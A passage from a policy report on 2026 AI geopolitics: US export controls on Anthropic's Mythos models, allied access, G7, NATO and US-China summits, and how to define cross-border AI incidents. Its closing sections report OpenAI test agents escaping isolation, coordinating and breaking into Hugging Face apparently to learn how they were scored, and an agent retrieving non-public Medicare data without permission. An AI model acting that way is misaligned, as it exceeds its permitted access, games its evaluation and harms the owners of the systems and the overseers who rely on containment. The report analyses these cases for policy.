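| 30 June | Withdraws the license requirement | Approved US organizations, with others to follow | The public worldwide, from 1 July |

The letter of 26 June let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to organizations named in an annex and to their foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time." All of the approved organizations were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A French engineer could therefore use the model at an approved American bank but not at a French power company. It's hard to see how that distinction kept Mythos 5 from Chinese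 or Russian intelligence, unless the department thought American companies guarded their accounts much better than French ones.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day to a short list of government-approved partners, Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported. The restrictions therefore went beyond the administration's dispute with Anthropic, which had been going on since early in the year over military uses of the company's models.

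In a letter on 30 June, Lutnick wrote that a license was "no longer required" for either model (quoted in Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). He said publicly that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026). Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked more harmless requests. The company had also promised the government earlier access to new models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

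Foreign partners did not immediately regain access to Mythos 5 when the license requirement ended. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. The next day it described access to both models as restored but did not mention the foreign partners. In late August it was still expanding Glasswing "in collaboration with our partners in the U.S. Government."

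### Whether the order was lawful

Mayer Brown's lawyers thought the order was new in several ways. The Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had also told companies that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought it had none. The order also covered every foreigner, while the military-intelligence rule names particular countries.

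Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, used Fable 5 and sued on 23 June to overturn the order (The Next Web, 2026). Four members of Congress, two from each party, had already sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions, which the Office of Representative Liccardo published. The members asked whether other models had the same capability, what evidence the department had, and whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first.

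These are mostly American questions, but the answers also affect allies. If the department is reading the law correctly, it can cut off foreign users of any American model without notice. The law firm Spencer Fane pointed out in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the letter of 30 June reserves the right to bring back the license requirement "should circumstances change." The letter does not define those circumstances or provide for notice or appeal.

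### A power company that loses the model

In an invented example, a power company in an allied European country receives access to Mythos 5 on 10 June as a Glasswing partner. It has the model examine a program that connects its office computers to the equipment in its substations. The next day the model finds that a forged maintenance message can open circuit breakers, and it writes an exploit that works on a test copy of the system. The company calls the program's supplier, a local firm with thirty employees, which sends a patch on 16 June. By then the company no longer has access to the model.

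The company can still run the old exploit against the patched program and see that it fails. But it can't ask Mythos 5 to look for a slightly different message that still works, and a small firm writing a patch in five days may well have missed one. The company can instead hire human testers, who might need weeks, or use a weaker model. Anthropic found that weaker models could reproduce the flaws in Amazon's report, which is mildly reassuring, but those flaws were simple.

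The company is still better off than if it had never had the model. The flaw already existed, and now the engineers can disconnect the office computers from the substations or post staff at the substations until they trust the patch. The danger comes from relying on the model. A company that had dismissed its human testers in May, expecting to replace them with Mythos 5, would be in serious trouble.

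More people also know about the flaw than before, some of them outside the company's own country. Anthropic required customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study jailbreaks, and its current program for security teams generally requires retention too. An American company could therefore still hold a description of a vulnerability in an ally's power grid after the ally had lost access to the model. Anthropic says it keeps the data to catch misuse, and there is no evidence that it has used the data for anything else. But Chatham House mentions reports that Anthropic's engineers help the NSA use Mythos in operations against adversaries, and a cautious European security official would consider those reports alongside the data retention.

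A short notice period would have prevented most of this. The order could have let existing partners finish checking flaws they had already found, under supervision if necessary. Instead it took effect immediately, and the exemption two weeks later left out foreign companies.

Anthropic's access rules have changed since then. Under the *Cyber Verification Program*, which it reorganized on 6 October, security teams apply for one of three tiers:

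- Defense Access covers checking and confirming flaws. Individuals can apply as well as organizations, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- Red Team Access covers simulated attacks and writing exploits, for up to 75 approved users in an organization.
- Specialized Access covers the most dangerous tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, for up to 25 users.

All three tiers include the Mythos models, and Glasswing's members move to Specialized Access. Our power company could now recheck its patch with Defense Access. To stage a full attack on its own grid, it would probably need Specialized Access. Anthropic reviews every application for that tier together with the US government, so Washington has a say in how thoroughly a foreign power company can test its own systems.

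### The G7 summit in Évian

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, met in Évian from 15 to 17 June, while both models were switched off. On the last day they had lunch with the heads of several AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Arthur Mensch of the French company Mistral AI. The leaders of India, South Korea and other guest countries also joined parts of the summit.

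French President Emmanuel Macron, the host, argued for wider access to Mythos. He thought Europe needed such tools to protect its energy, water, communications and health networks, according to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*. He also called for better regulation of AI and warned of "non-cooperation between democracies" (Al-Monitor, 2026). European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said it was in both sides' interest that "our citizens and companies can safely use the best AI models" (Arab News' *Trump and G7 leaders discuss future of AI*).

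The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models. Stargardter (2026), in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, reported that Macron expected progress within weeks. The controls ended two weeks later, but published accounts attribute this to talks between Anthropic and the Commerce Department, and none of the commitments in Lutnick's letter of 30 June concerns allies. Macron's lobbying may still have helped, since the administration knew how the leaders in Évian viewed the order.

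The summit's texts are more cautious than the talks were. The G7 leaders asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of frontier AI, and asked the group's cyber experts to share more information "as appropriate." *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) quotes a further agreement to share data, impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models. Shared evaluations would be useful to a government that has no institute like AISI, but they would not let a power company check a patch.

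The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto counted 182 commitments from the summit. Critical minerals had the most, with 35, and access to AI models was not among the nine leading subjects. A month after the summit, Bitter still called the trusted-partners program a "reported" initiative. Such a program would need a list of countries, rules for choosing companies within them, and some promise about what happens when Washington becomes worried again. Allies care most about that promise, which an American administration would be least willing to give.

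### The NATO summit in Ankara

NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after the controls ended. Their declaration deals mainly with military spending, weapons production and Ukraine. European members and Canada raised their core defense investment by more than $139 billion in 2025, and the allies announced more than $50 billion in new purchases.

The leaders' declaration covers AI in half a sentence. After referring to a shared "warfighting cloud," the leaders state that they are "adopting powerful AI models." They do not say which models, who would supply them or whether a supplier's government could withdraw them. The declaration does not record what any ally had asked for on the subject.

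The omission is odd, because one member of the alliance had just switched off a defensive tool for all the others. The members may have preferred to settle access quietly with Washington, or Ukraine and spending may have taken up all the time. Either way, an ally that builds its military networks around an American model has no assurance from Ankara that the model will keep working.

### Europe, Britain, Canada, Japan and India

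The European Commission's first public response to the June order was mild, saying that the controls "should not be discriminatory." The EU had more reason than most to be annoyed, because it had negotiated for weeks, received Anthropic's offer in early June and, according to Chatham House, lost its access within days. The Commission had persuaded Anthropic, but it could do little once the US government overruled the company.

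Britain had been in a stronger position since April because of AISI, which later helped test Fable 5's safeguards. The institute's access depends on years of joint work and on skills that Anthropic wants. But AISI is a foreign institution too, and Chatham House says the June restrictions shut out foreign safety institutes, among others.

Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney pointed to the shutdown before the G7 as a reason not to depend too much on American technology, according to The State of AI. European officials again called for "AI sovereignty." In India, the loss of Fable 5 prompted similar demands for homegrown models (Business Today, 2026). Japan's position is less clear. The country is on the *Financial Times* list of Glasswing countries, and Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi attended the lunch with the AI executives.

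After June, allies understandably want sovereignty in AI, but they will not have it soon. Chatham House's analysts do not expect the next big advance in cyber capability to come from outside the United States or China. A European model a year behind the leading ones would still be useful for routine checks, and the US government could not cut off access to it.

### Restricting the models or sharing them

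The best argument for keeping access narrow is that every additional user is another account a spy could steal or misuse, and that an American agency can inspect a domestic company more easily than a foreign one. This argument has limits, because someone who steals a password to Mythos 5 does not get its weights, and Anthropic can close the account once it notices. The government could easily have defended a short suspension while it investigated a suspected jailbreak. But it did not give a good enough reason for keeping foreign defenders out after approving more than a hundred American organizations, a figure that The State of AI attributes to Reuters.

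A restriction also gives the United States leverage. That leverage worked on Anthropic, which made a series of promises to get its models back. There is no public evidence that Washington asked an ally for anything in return for access. Such a demand might succeed once or twice, but allies would then look for other suppliers, and the cheapest alternatives are Chinese open-weight models that Washington can't control.

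The third argument for limiting access is that it gives a few organizations time to fix the most important software before attackers catch up. In June, Anthropic expected other companies to have models as good as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. By that month, its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Flaws take longer to patch than to find, so one could conclude that more users, including those in allied countries, would only add to the maintainers' backlog.

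But foreign defenders can also shorten the queue of reported flaws by confirming real ones, discarding false alarms and writing patches. They are also the only people likely to examine their own national software, and some of the worst flaws in an ally's power grid won't be in Microsoft or Cisco products. An attack on that ally can also reach American companies with offices or suppliers there, as the NotPetya attack on Ukraine did.

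Chatham House adds that restrictions just before release don't slow the development of new models, and that shutting out allied institutes leaves everyone with less evidence in a crisis such as a financial crash. On balance, the case for sharing with allied defenders is stronger, provided they meet the same security conditions as American defenders. There is also a good case for restricting exploit-writing to a small number of vetted teams, though nationality is a poor substitute for vetting. Anthropic's three tiers are a reasonable attempt at such a restriction.

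### Whether middle powers do better together

Chatham House uses "middle powers" for countries that have some influence but cannot match the United States or China in AI. It thinks they can either align with one of the superpowers, offering public data, energy or favorable treatment in return for models and data centers, or coordinate with one another. Alignment may bring benefits, but it doesn't guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. Chatham House published this on 3 June, nine days before the order showed that even close allies had no such guarantee.

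One plan for coordination starts with the existing network of government AI institutes, which includes the EU, Britain, Japan and Kenya. The members would share information about threats and would support teams that could help one another across borders. They would also bargain with AI companies as a bloc, using as leverage the companies' need for customers' trust and a stable world to sell in. Countries such as Switzerland, Singapore and Britain could host private lines of communication for a crisis.

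Sharing information is the most convincing part of the proposal. If AISI tests a model, Belgium doesn't need to repeat the test, and a small country could borrow specialists to check a patch for its power grid. Chatham House admits that the network was not designed for political action, but little of this cooperation requires it.

Bargaining as a bloc is less promising because it assumes that the company decides who gets access, and in June Anthropic was willing to serve the EU but could not. The middle powers would have to bargain with Washington, and they have more to offer it together than separately, including markets that American AI companies badly want. They could reasonably ask for something modest, such as a month's notice before a cutoff, or permission for power companies and hospitals to finish checking flaws they have already found.

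A group of countries could also prepare for a cutoff, without anyone's permission, by keeping a good open-weight model running on shared computers, with people who know how to use it. This model would find fewer flaws than Mythos 5 and raise more false alarms, but a power company with a patch to check on 16 June would have been much better off using it than waiting.

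## What the United States and China said and agreed at their 2026 summits

America's allies spent much of 2026 asking to use the strongest American models. China could not expect access, and its talks with the United States dealt with the risks of AI instead. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. An agreement on AI was announced after each meeting, but some of the announcements committed the two governments to far more than others.

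### Four kinds of result

In this section, leaders have raised a topic if someone present says they discussed it. A government has recorded a topic if the topic appears in its readout, the summary it publishes of the meeting. The two sides have agreed on a dialogue if both say they will hold further talks on the topic. A commitment is a promise specific enough that a government could clearly break it.

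Suppose the two presidents discuss the water utility's flawed remote-access program. Their governments would be making a commitment if they promised to warn each other within two days of finding a serious flaw in software that both countries' utilities use. But Trump could mention the program to reporters, the Chinese foreign ministry could include it in its summary of the talks, and officials could meet in Geneva to discuss it without either government committing to anything or the pumps becoming any safer.

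| Summit | Result | Who announced it | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | "Guardrails" for AI | Trump | Topic raised |
| Beijing | A protocol to keep strong models from criminals and terrorists | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | Topic raised |
| Beijing | Talks between the two governments on AI | Bessent and China's foreign ministry | Dialogue agreed |
| Washington | A regular AI dialogue | Both governments, in writing | Dialogue agreed |
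| Washington | A channel for AI incidents | Both governments, in writing | Commitment to set it up |
| Washington | Use of the term "super intelligence" | The White House | Commitment, according to one side |
| Shenzhen | AI in general | Chinese state media, in one sentence | Topic recorded |
| Shenzhen | "Minimum guardrails" | A news report | Topic raised |
| Shenzhen | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Bessent | Commitment, according to one side |

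### The talks before 2026

Joe Biden and Xi agreed on an AI dialogue in San Francisco in November 2023, and officials held the first round in Geneva on 14 May 2024. In Lima in November 2024, the two presidents committed to keeping humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, though neither country can easily inspect the other's chain of command. The second round never took place after Trump returned to office, according to Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Busan in October 2025, they raised AI as a promising area for cooperation but did not restart the talks.

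### Beijing, May

On the Sunday before the Beijing summit, American officials told reporters that they wanted to "open up a conversation" about whether to create a channel of communication on AI, according to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026). Semafor's *Trump trip to China to focus on Iran, AI, and trade* reported that one official expected any discussion to be preliminary. Two others told Reuters that substantive commitments were unlikely, according to Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves*. That article also cites a source who said that China had proposed a formal dialogue led by Bessent and Chinese vice finance minister Liao Min, though neither man's department specializes in AI.

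According to Fudan University's summary, the *Wall Street Journal* listed three risks that the two sides were considering: frontier models that fail or escape control, autonomous weapons, and large attacks by terrorists or cybercriminals using open-source models. Bessent concentrated on the last. On 14 May he told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep such groups from obtaining the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

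Trump was vaguer when he spoke to reporters on the flight home. He said that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails." Asked what kind, he answered, "The standard guardrails that we talk about all the time." When a reporter suggested biological, nuclear and cyber risks, he replied, "Could be, yeah," according to the transcript in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Speaks to Reporters On Board Air Force One* (2026). There is no standard set of AI guardrails that the two governments could have had in mind, so his remarks show only that the subject came up.

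Cyberattacks came up again later in the same conversation on the plane, without any reference to AI. Trump said that he had raised Chinese attacks on the United States and that Xi had raised American attacks on China in response. A reporter then asked about code that China was putting into American infrastructure for use in a conflict. Trump called this "very possible" and added that the United States was "doing things to them." He treated the danger to infrastructure here as an ordinary part of a rivalry in which both states hack each other.

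Neither government mentioned AI or cyberattacks in its written summaries. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) describes two new bodies, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, and is detailed enough to cover poultry imports from states free of bird flu. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) and a summary of the next day's meeting, *President Xi Jinping Holds a Private Meeting* (2026). In the first, Xi asks for better use of diplomatic and military channels, but not in connection with AI.

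The leaders may have discussed AI more than these omissions suggest. Governments leave awkward or unfinished business out of readouts, and The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) gives examples from the same meeting. China omitted rare earths, which the White House had featured, and the White House omitted Taiwan, which Xi had called the most important issue between the two countries. The American fact sheet was also written mainly for farmers, workers and manufacturers. Still, Bessent called the planned talks on AI protocols one of the summit's three most important achievements, along with those on trade and investment. The fact sheet has a section on the other two but no sentence about AI.

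China confirmed the dialogue on 19 May, four days after Trump left. In answer to a question, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed on a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He gave no date or agenda. Bessent had said talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but China did not confirm that timetable, according to the newsletter aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The talks began about four months later.

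### Washington, September

In July, Reuters reported that Bessent would lead the American side in the Trump administration's first AI talks with China, to be held before Xi's visit. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, who also advises companies at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, expected little from a first meeting beyond basic terms, "like what defines a frontier AI model," according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Asia Times (2026) reported that the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property were likely to top the agenda.

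The two teams discussed AI during trade consultations on the weekend before the summit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid and constructive. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent concentrated on creating a channel for incidents. Fudan University's analysts had explained in May that trade negotiators were handling AI because they already met regularly and no other channel was as stable. The analysts therefore expected the AI talks to lean toward trade. Such talks could easily cover export controls, but dealing with a flaw in a power grid's software would need people with different skills.

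Late on the last Friday of the visit, the White House announced the results in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China published its own list of eight points the next day in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), where AI comes seventh, just before the loan of two pandas to Atlanta's zoo. The passages on AI are nearly the same:

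| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Cyberattacks | Nothing | Nothing |

The matching sentences suggest that officials negotiated the wording together, which makes the different names more surprising. The White House said the two sides had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." Trump prefers the new term because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake," according to Prokerala's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout and doesn't mention any agreement about terms. Perhaps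 Xi merely didn't object to the American name, and the White House reported this as consent.

The name could matter later because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. By that definition, a dialogue on superintelligence might exclude models like Mythos. The White House evidently means AI in general, so the two texts probably describe the same talks. But the two governments gave different accounts of the most easily checked result, which is a reason to be careful with results that only one of them has reported.

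Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, soon set a limit on the talks. He wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control," according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Washington and Beijing can still promise to warn each other about an attack, since that would not make rules for anyone else.

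Some Chinese experts want the talks to lead to arrangements that include more countries, though Kratsios's position rules out much of what they propose. In May, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University proposed extending the understanding on nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia and taking it to the United Nations. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argued that a few technological powers should not keep AI governance to themselves.

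### Shenzhen, November

At Shenzhen the two presidents publicly disagreed about AI regulation. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and rejected global rules, while Xi called for cooperation on safety and for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). The two countries could still cooperate on safety without global regulation, for instance by comparing how they test models.

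The presidents also agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). This is a weak source for an agreement between two heads of state, and the phrase alone would not commit either government to anything specific. In the same report, Trump says that he and Xi discussed superintelligence with great interest but did not go into what the term means. Discussing a definition would have been useful, since the White House had announced a dialogue on the subject two months earlier.

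Bessent gave a more specific account to CNBC on 20 November. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and he counted this among the main achievements of the trip (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). If China understands the agreement the same way, it is a commitment that covers far more than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons.

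But "involved" is a weaker word than "control," since an officer who spends two seconds approving a target a computer chose is involved in the decision. It is also unclear what counts as a military decision in a cyberattack. An AI agent that breaks into a network for an army may make thousands of small choices in an hour, and it would lose most of its advantage if a person had to take part in each one. Neither military is likely to have accepted that, so the understanding probably covers weapons but not hacking.

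Bessent's record is another reason for caution. In May he announced a protocol on criminals and terrorists, but neither government's September text included it. He may have described a real intention that the negotiators later dropped or postponed, and the same could happen to the understanding on military decisions.

### Whether the dialogue met by November

Both September texts set a date for the "next exchange," and the word "next" suggests that the governments counted the September talks as the first. It is less clear what they meant by "exchange." The South Korean news agency Yonhap, in a report carried by Prokerala, said the phrase appeared to refer to the meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen. The two men met there on 19 November and discussed AI, so on this reading they kept to the schedule.

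Berkowitz read the phrase as a deadline for a meeting of the new dialogue itself. The Shenzhen summit does not show whether officials held one. A conversation between presidents can authorize officials to work on a problem, but it can't replace that work. Two delegations spent the 2024 round in Geneva on AI alone, while the presidents at Shenzhen also had to deal with tariffs, farm exports and oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz.

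### How far Mythos caused the talks

The best evidence that Mythos led to the talks comes from officials. Before the Beijing summit, White House officials told Reuters that systems like Mythos made a channel with China essential to avoid conflicts arising from their use. Other officials told the *Los Angeles Times* that alarm over Mythos in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions about reviving an emergency channel (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Bessent was almost certainly referring to Mythos when he spoke, in an interview before the summit, of "a step change in the power of one large language model" over the previous month. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) quotes the remark.

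The *Los Angeles Times* quotes a person who urged the incoming Trump team to continue Biden's dialogue and found that they "didn't seem particularly interested." The person said this had changed in the weeks before the article. Trump had originally planned to meet Xi in Beijing in March, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but postponed the trip because of the war with Iran. Had he gone then, the White House would probably have had much less to say about AI.

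The analyst Lizzi Lee wrote in the DigiChina forum that Mythos had "at least partly" driven the momentum before the summit. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential Beijing think tank, cited the model as an example of how fast AI was advancing. But Guo did not mention Mythos in the statement of 19 May, and the officials who described alarm in Beijing spoke anonymously to an American newspaper.

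Chinese interest in the talks also predated the model. At Davos in January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for reviving the official dialogue, and in February Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks, according to aisafetychina. Neither spoke for the government, but Beijing probably needed less persuading than Washington to hold talks.

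Outside commentators gave their own reasons for holding talks. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, argued that Mythos showed the need for a dialogue between technical experts. Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote that the administration was right to put AI on the agenda because Chinese models would soon have similar abilities. These arguments are little evidence of why the governments held talks, since Washington may have reached the same conclusion independently.

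Mythos therefore very likely explains why the Trump administration wanted to discuss AI in May, but it explains less of what followed. By September, Chinese companies had released strong models of their own. By November, the reported results concerned superintelligence and military decisions, which would have come up even if no model had ever found software vulnerabilities.

### Cyber risk in the agreed texts

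The talks began with alarm about hacking, but neither the May readouts nor the September passages on AI mention cyberattacks, software flaws or infrastructure. The texts do not define "AI incident". The term could include an attack on a power grid, and the negotiators may have intended it to.

In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi promised that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets over computer networks to benefit its own companies. The promise did not cover ordinary espionage, and analysts disagreed about how well China kept it. Before the Beijing summit, some analysts told Reuters that a similar agreement could cover malicious uses of AI.

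Trump's remarks on the plane suggest why no such agreement followed. The two countries hack each other, and their intelligence services would be reluctant to stop or to help a rival fix its software. Neither government could easily check whether the other was keeping a promise not to use AI against its infrastructure.

Bessent's idea of a protocol on criminals and terrorists avoids this problem, because both governments want to keep strong models away from them. Analysts at Fudan University similarly wrote that he had moved the conversation toward a threat that both sides could acknowledge. But such a protocol would have to cover open-weight models, so China would have to restrain some of its most successful companies, and the United States would gain more from that than China. This may be why the idea had disappeared by September, although neither government has explained its absence.

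### Whether regular contact is progress

The *Manila Times* report *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) describes Xi's visit to Washington as "marked more by pomp than substance." Junmin Wang, a sociologist at the University of Memphis, wrote in the DigiChina forum that the Beijing summit was "almost unfruitful" on science and technology. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) reports few major new deals from Beijing and predicts that future meetings will manage tensions without resolving them.

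Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) accepted that the Washington summit had brought no breakthrough, but thought its working groups could keep disputes from escalating. Wang partly agrees, and considers the new trade and investment boards an important achievement because they make surprise moves less likely. An AI dialogue could be useful in the same way. If a Chinese-made agent gets out of control and disrupts an American port, American officials who have met their Chinese counterparts several times are more likely to believe them when they say it was an accident.

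The earlier dialogue is the best guide to whether talks lead to commitments. The Geneva meeting came six months after the agreement in San Francisco, and the statement on nuclear weapons came six months later. In 2026 the first talks came four months after the Beijing summit, and Bessent announced the understanding on military decisions two months after that. If his account is right, the second attempt has gone faster. But such talks can easily end, since one change of president stopped the earlier dialogue for two years.

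American skeptics have a stronger objection: talking might do harm. Fudan University summarizes the view of some Washington think tanks that China uses dialogue to delay American restrictions while it catches up. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks safety talks can help the relationship but wants tighter export controls alongside them. The events of 2026 give the skeptics little support so far. According to BigGo Finance, the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced chips just before the Shenzhen meeting, so the dialogue had evidently not prevented it from acting.

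A deeper disagreement concerns whose standards the two countries would adopt. Bessent said in May that the United States would put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI models and then take them to the rest of the world. Cai, the Fudan scholar, wrote in the same week that China would not let itself be "folded passively" into rules the United States had written alone. The two governments can leave this unresolved as long as they only exchange views, but they would have to face it as soon as they tried to agree on how to test a model or when to withhold one.

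On balance, the contact is worth having, mainly because it takes little effort and could matter a great deal in an emergency. But on the narrower problem of AI models that find software flaws, the skeptics have the better case, because in three summits the two governments promised nothing that would get a flaw fixed sooner or keep an exploit from being used.

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University suggested a more modest program in May. She called a sweeping agreement unrealistic and proposed technical exchanges on how to evaluate models, joint or parallel exercises, and work on shared terms. Neither side would have to reveal a secret flaw or stop spying. The program would need engineers and security specialists to take part, but so far trade negotiators have handled most of the talks.

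## What counts as an AI incident between states

The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026 is the only result of the three summits that would help in an emergency. A notification channel is an agreed line for one government to tell another about an incident, but neither government has said publicly what counts as one. Berkowitz pointed out at the time that it was unclear how serious an event would have to be to be reported, or what each side would tell the other. By 17 November the governments had also not said who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

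### What Bessent proposed

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security to Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, according to an Associated Press story in ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent presented it as a way to communicate, not a treaty, and that the American side kept chip export controls out of the talks. Beijing did not say that day whether it accepted.

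Two weeks later Bessent named some of the risks he had discussed with He. They included AI agents that nobody controls and non-state actors who use AI for cyber or biological threats (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). The risks he named did not include attacks by the two governments.

The September texts reduced all this to the word "incidents." Bessent discussed the subject again in a speech on 10 November, but reports of it differ. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) mentions a direct alert channel for serious AI incidents. EconoTimes reports that each government would warn the other about incidents involving its own models, while The Yeshiva World's *NO ILLUSIONS* limits the alerts to the most powerful systems.

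These versions would cover different events. If Chinese criminals used Claude to attack an American bank, the attack could affect American national security. But a rule about each country's own models would require the United States to warn China, because Claude is an American model.

It is better to start by defining an AI incident broadly, as an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm. Several cases from the past two years show where this definition needs to be narrower.

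### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They mainly seemed to be trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

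OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot." California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*Los Angeles Times*, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026).

Hugging Face is based in New York, so American courts can deal with the case. If the agents had instead broken into ModelScope, a similar platform run by the Chinese company Alibaba, officials in Beijing would have seen hundreds of coordinated agents attacking a Chinese company from American computers. They could easily have mistaken this for an intelligence operation. A definition of an AI incident between states therefore has to require that the event crosses a border, but it should not require that anyone intended harm.

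### The Medicare portal

The Australian case crossed a border. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

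OpenAI discovered the intrusion weeks later, while reviewing billions of past agent runs. At 2:42 a.m. on 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email the next afternoon, during their daily check of the inbox. After a weekend, the agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber coordinator heard about it on 19 September.

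| Period | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Before OpenAI's security team recorded the intrusion | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| Before OpenAI emailed Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| Before the prime minister's office heard | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |
| Total | 19 June to 19 September | 92 days |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may have been affected. Albanese said the agent was not believed to have reached any personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). His government set up a task force and ordered a rapid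 review.

Some researchers then doubted that the agent had hacked anything. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reports that, in archived copies, the portal's code directed visitors to a part of the site that required no password. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it was still unclear whether this was a hack in the normal sense.

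OpenAI's email to the agency suggests that the agent did more than follow a link. The company says the agent got the server to carry out instructions, read parts of internal files and created a small test file. A badly configured site can still be broken into, as with the utility that never changed its factory password. But the dispute shows the risk of building the definition on the word "hack," because two governments could spend days arguing over it. A more useful test is whether the AI system did something on another country's computers that their owner had not permitted.

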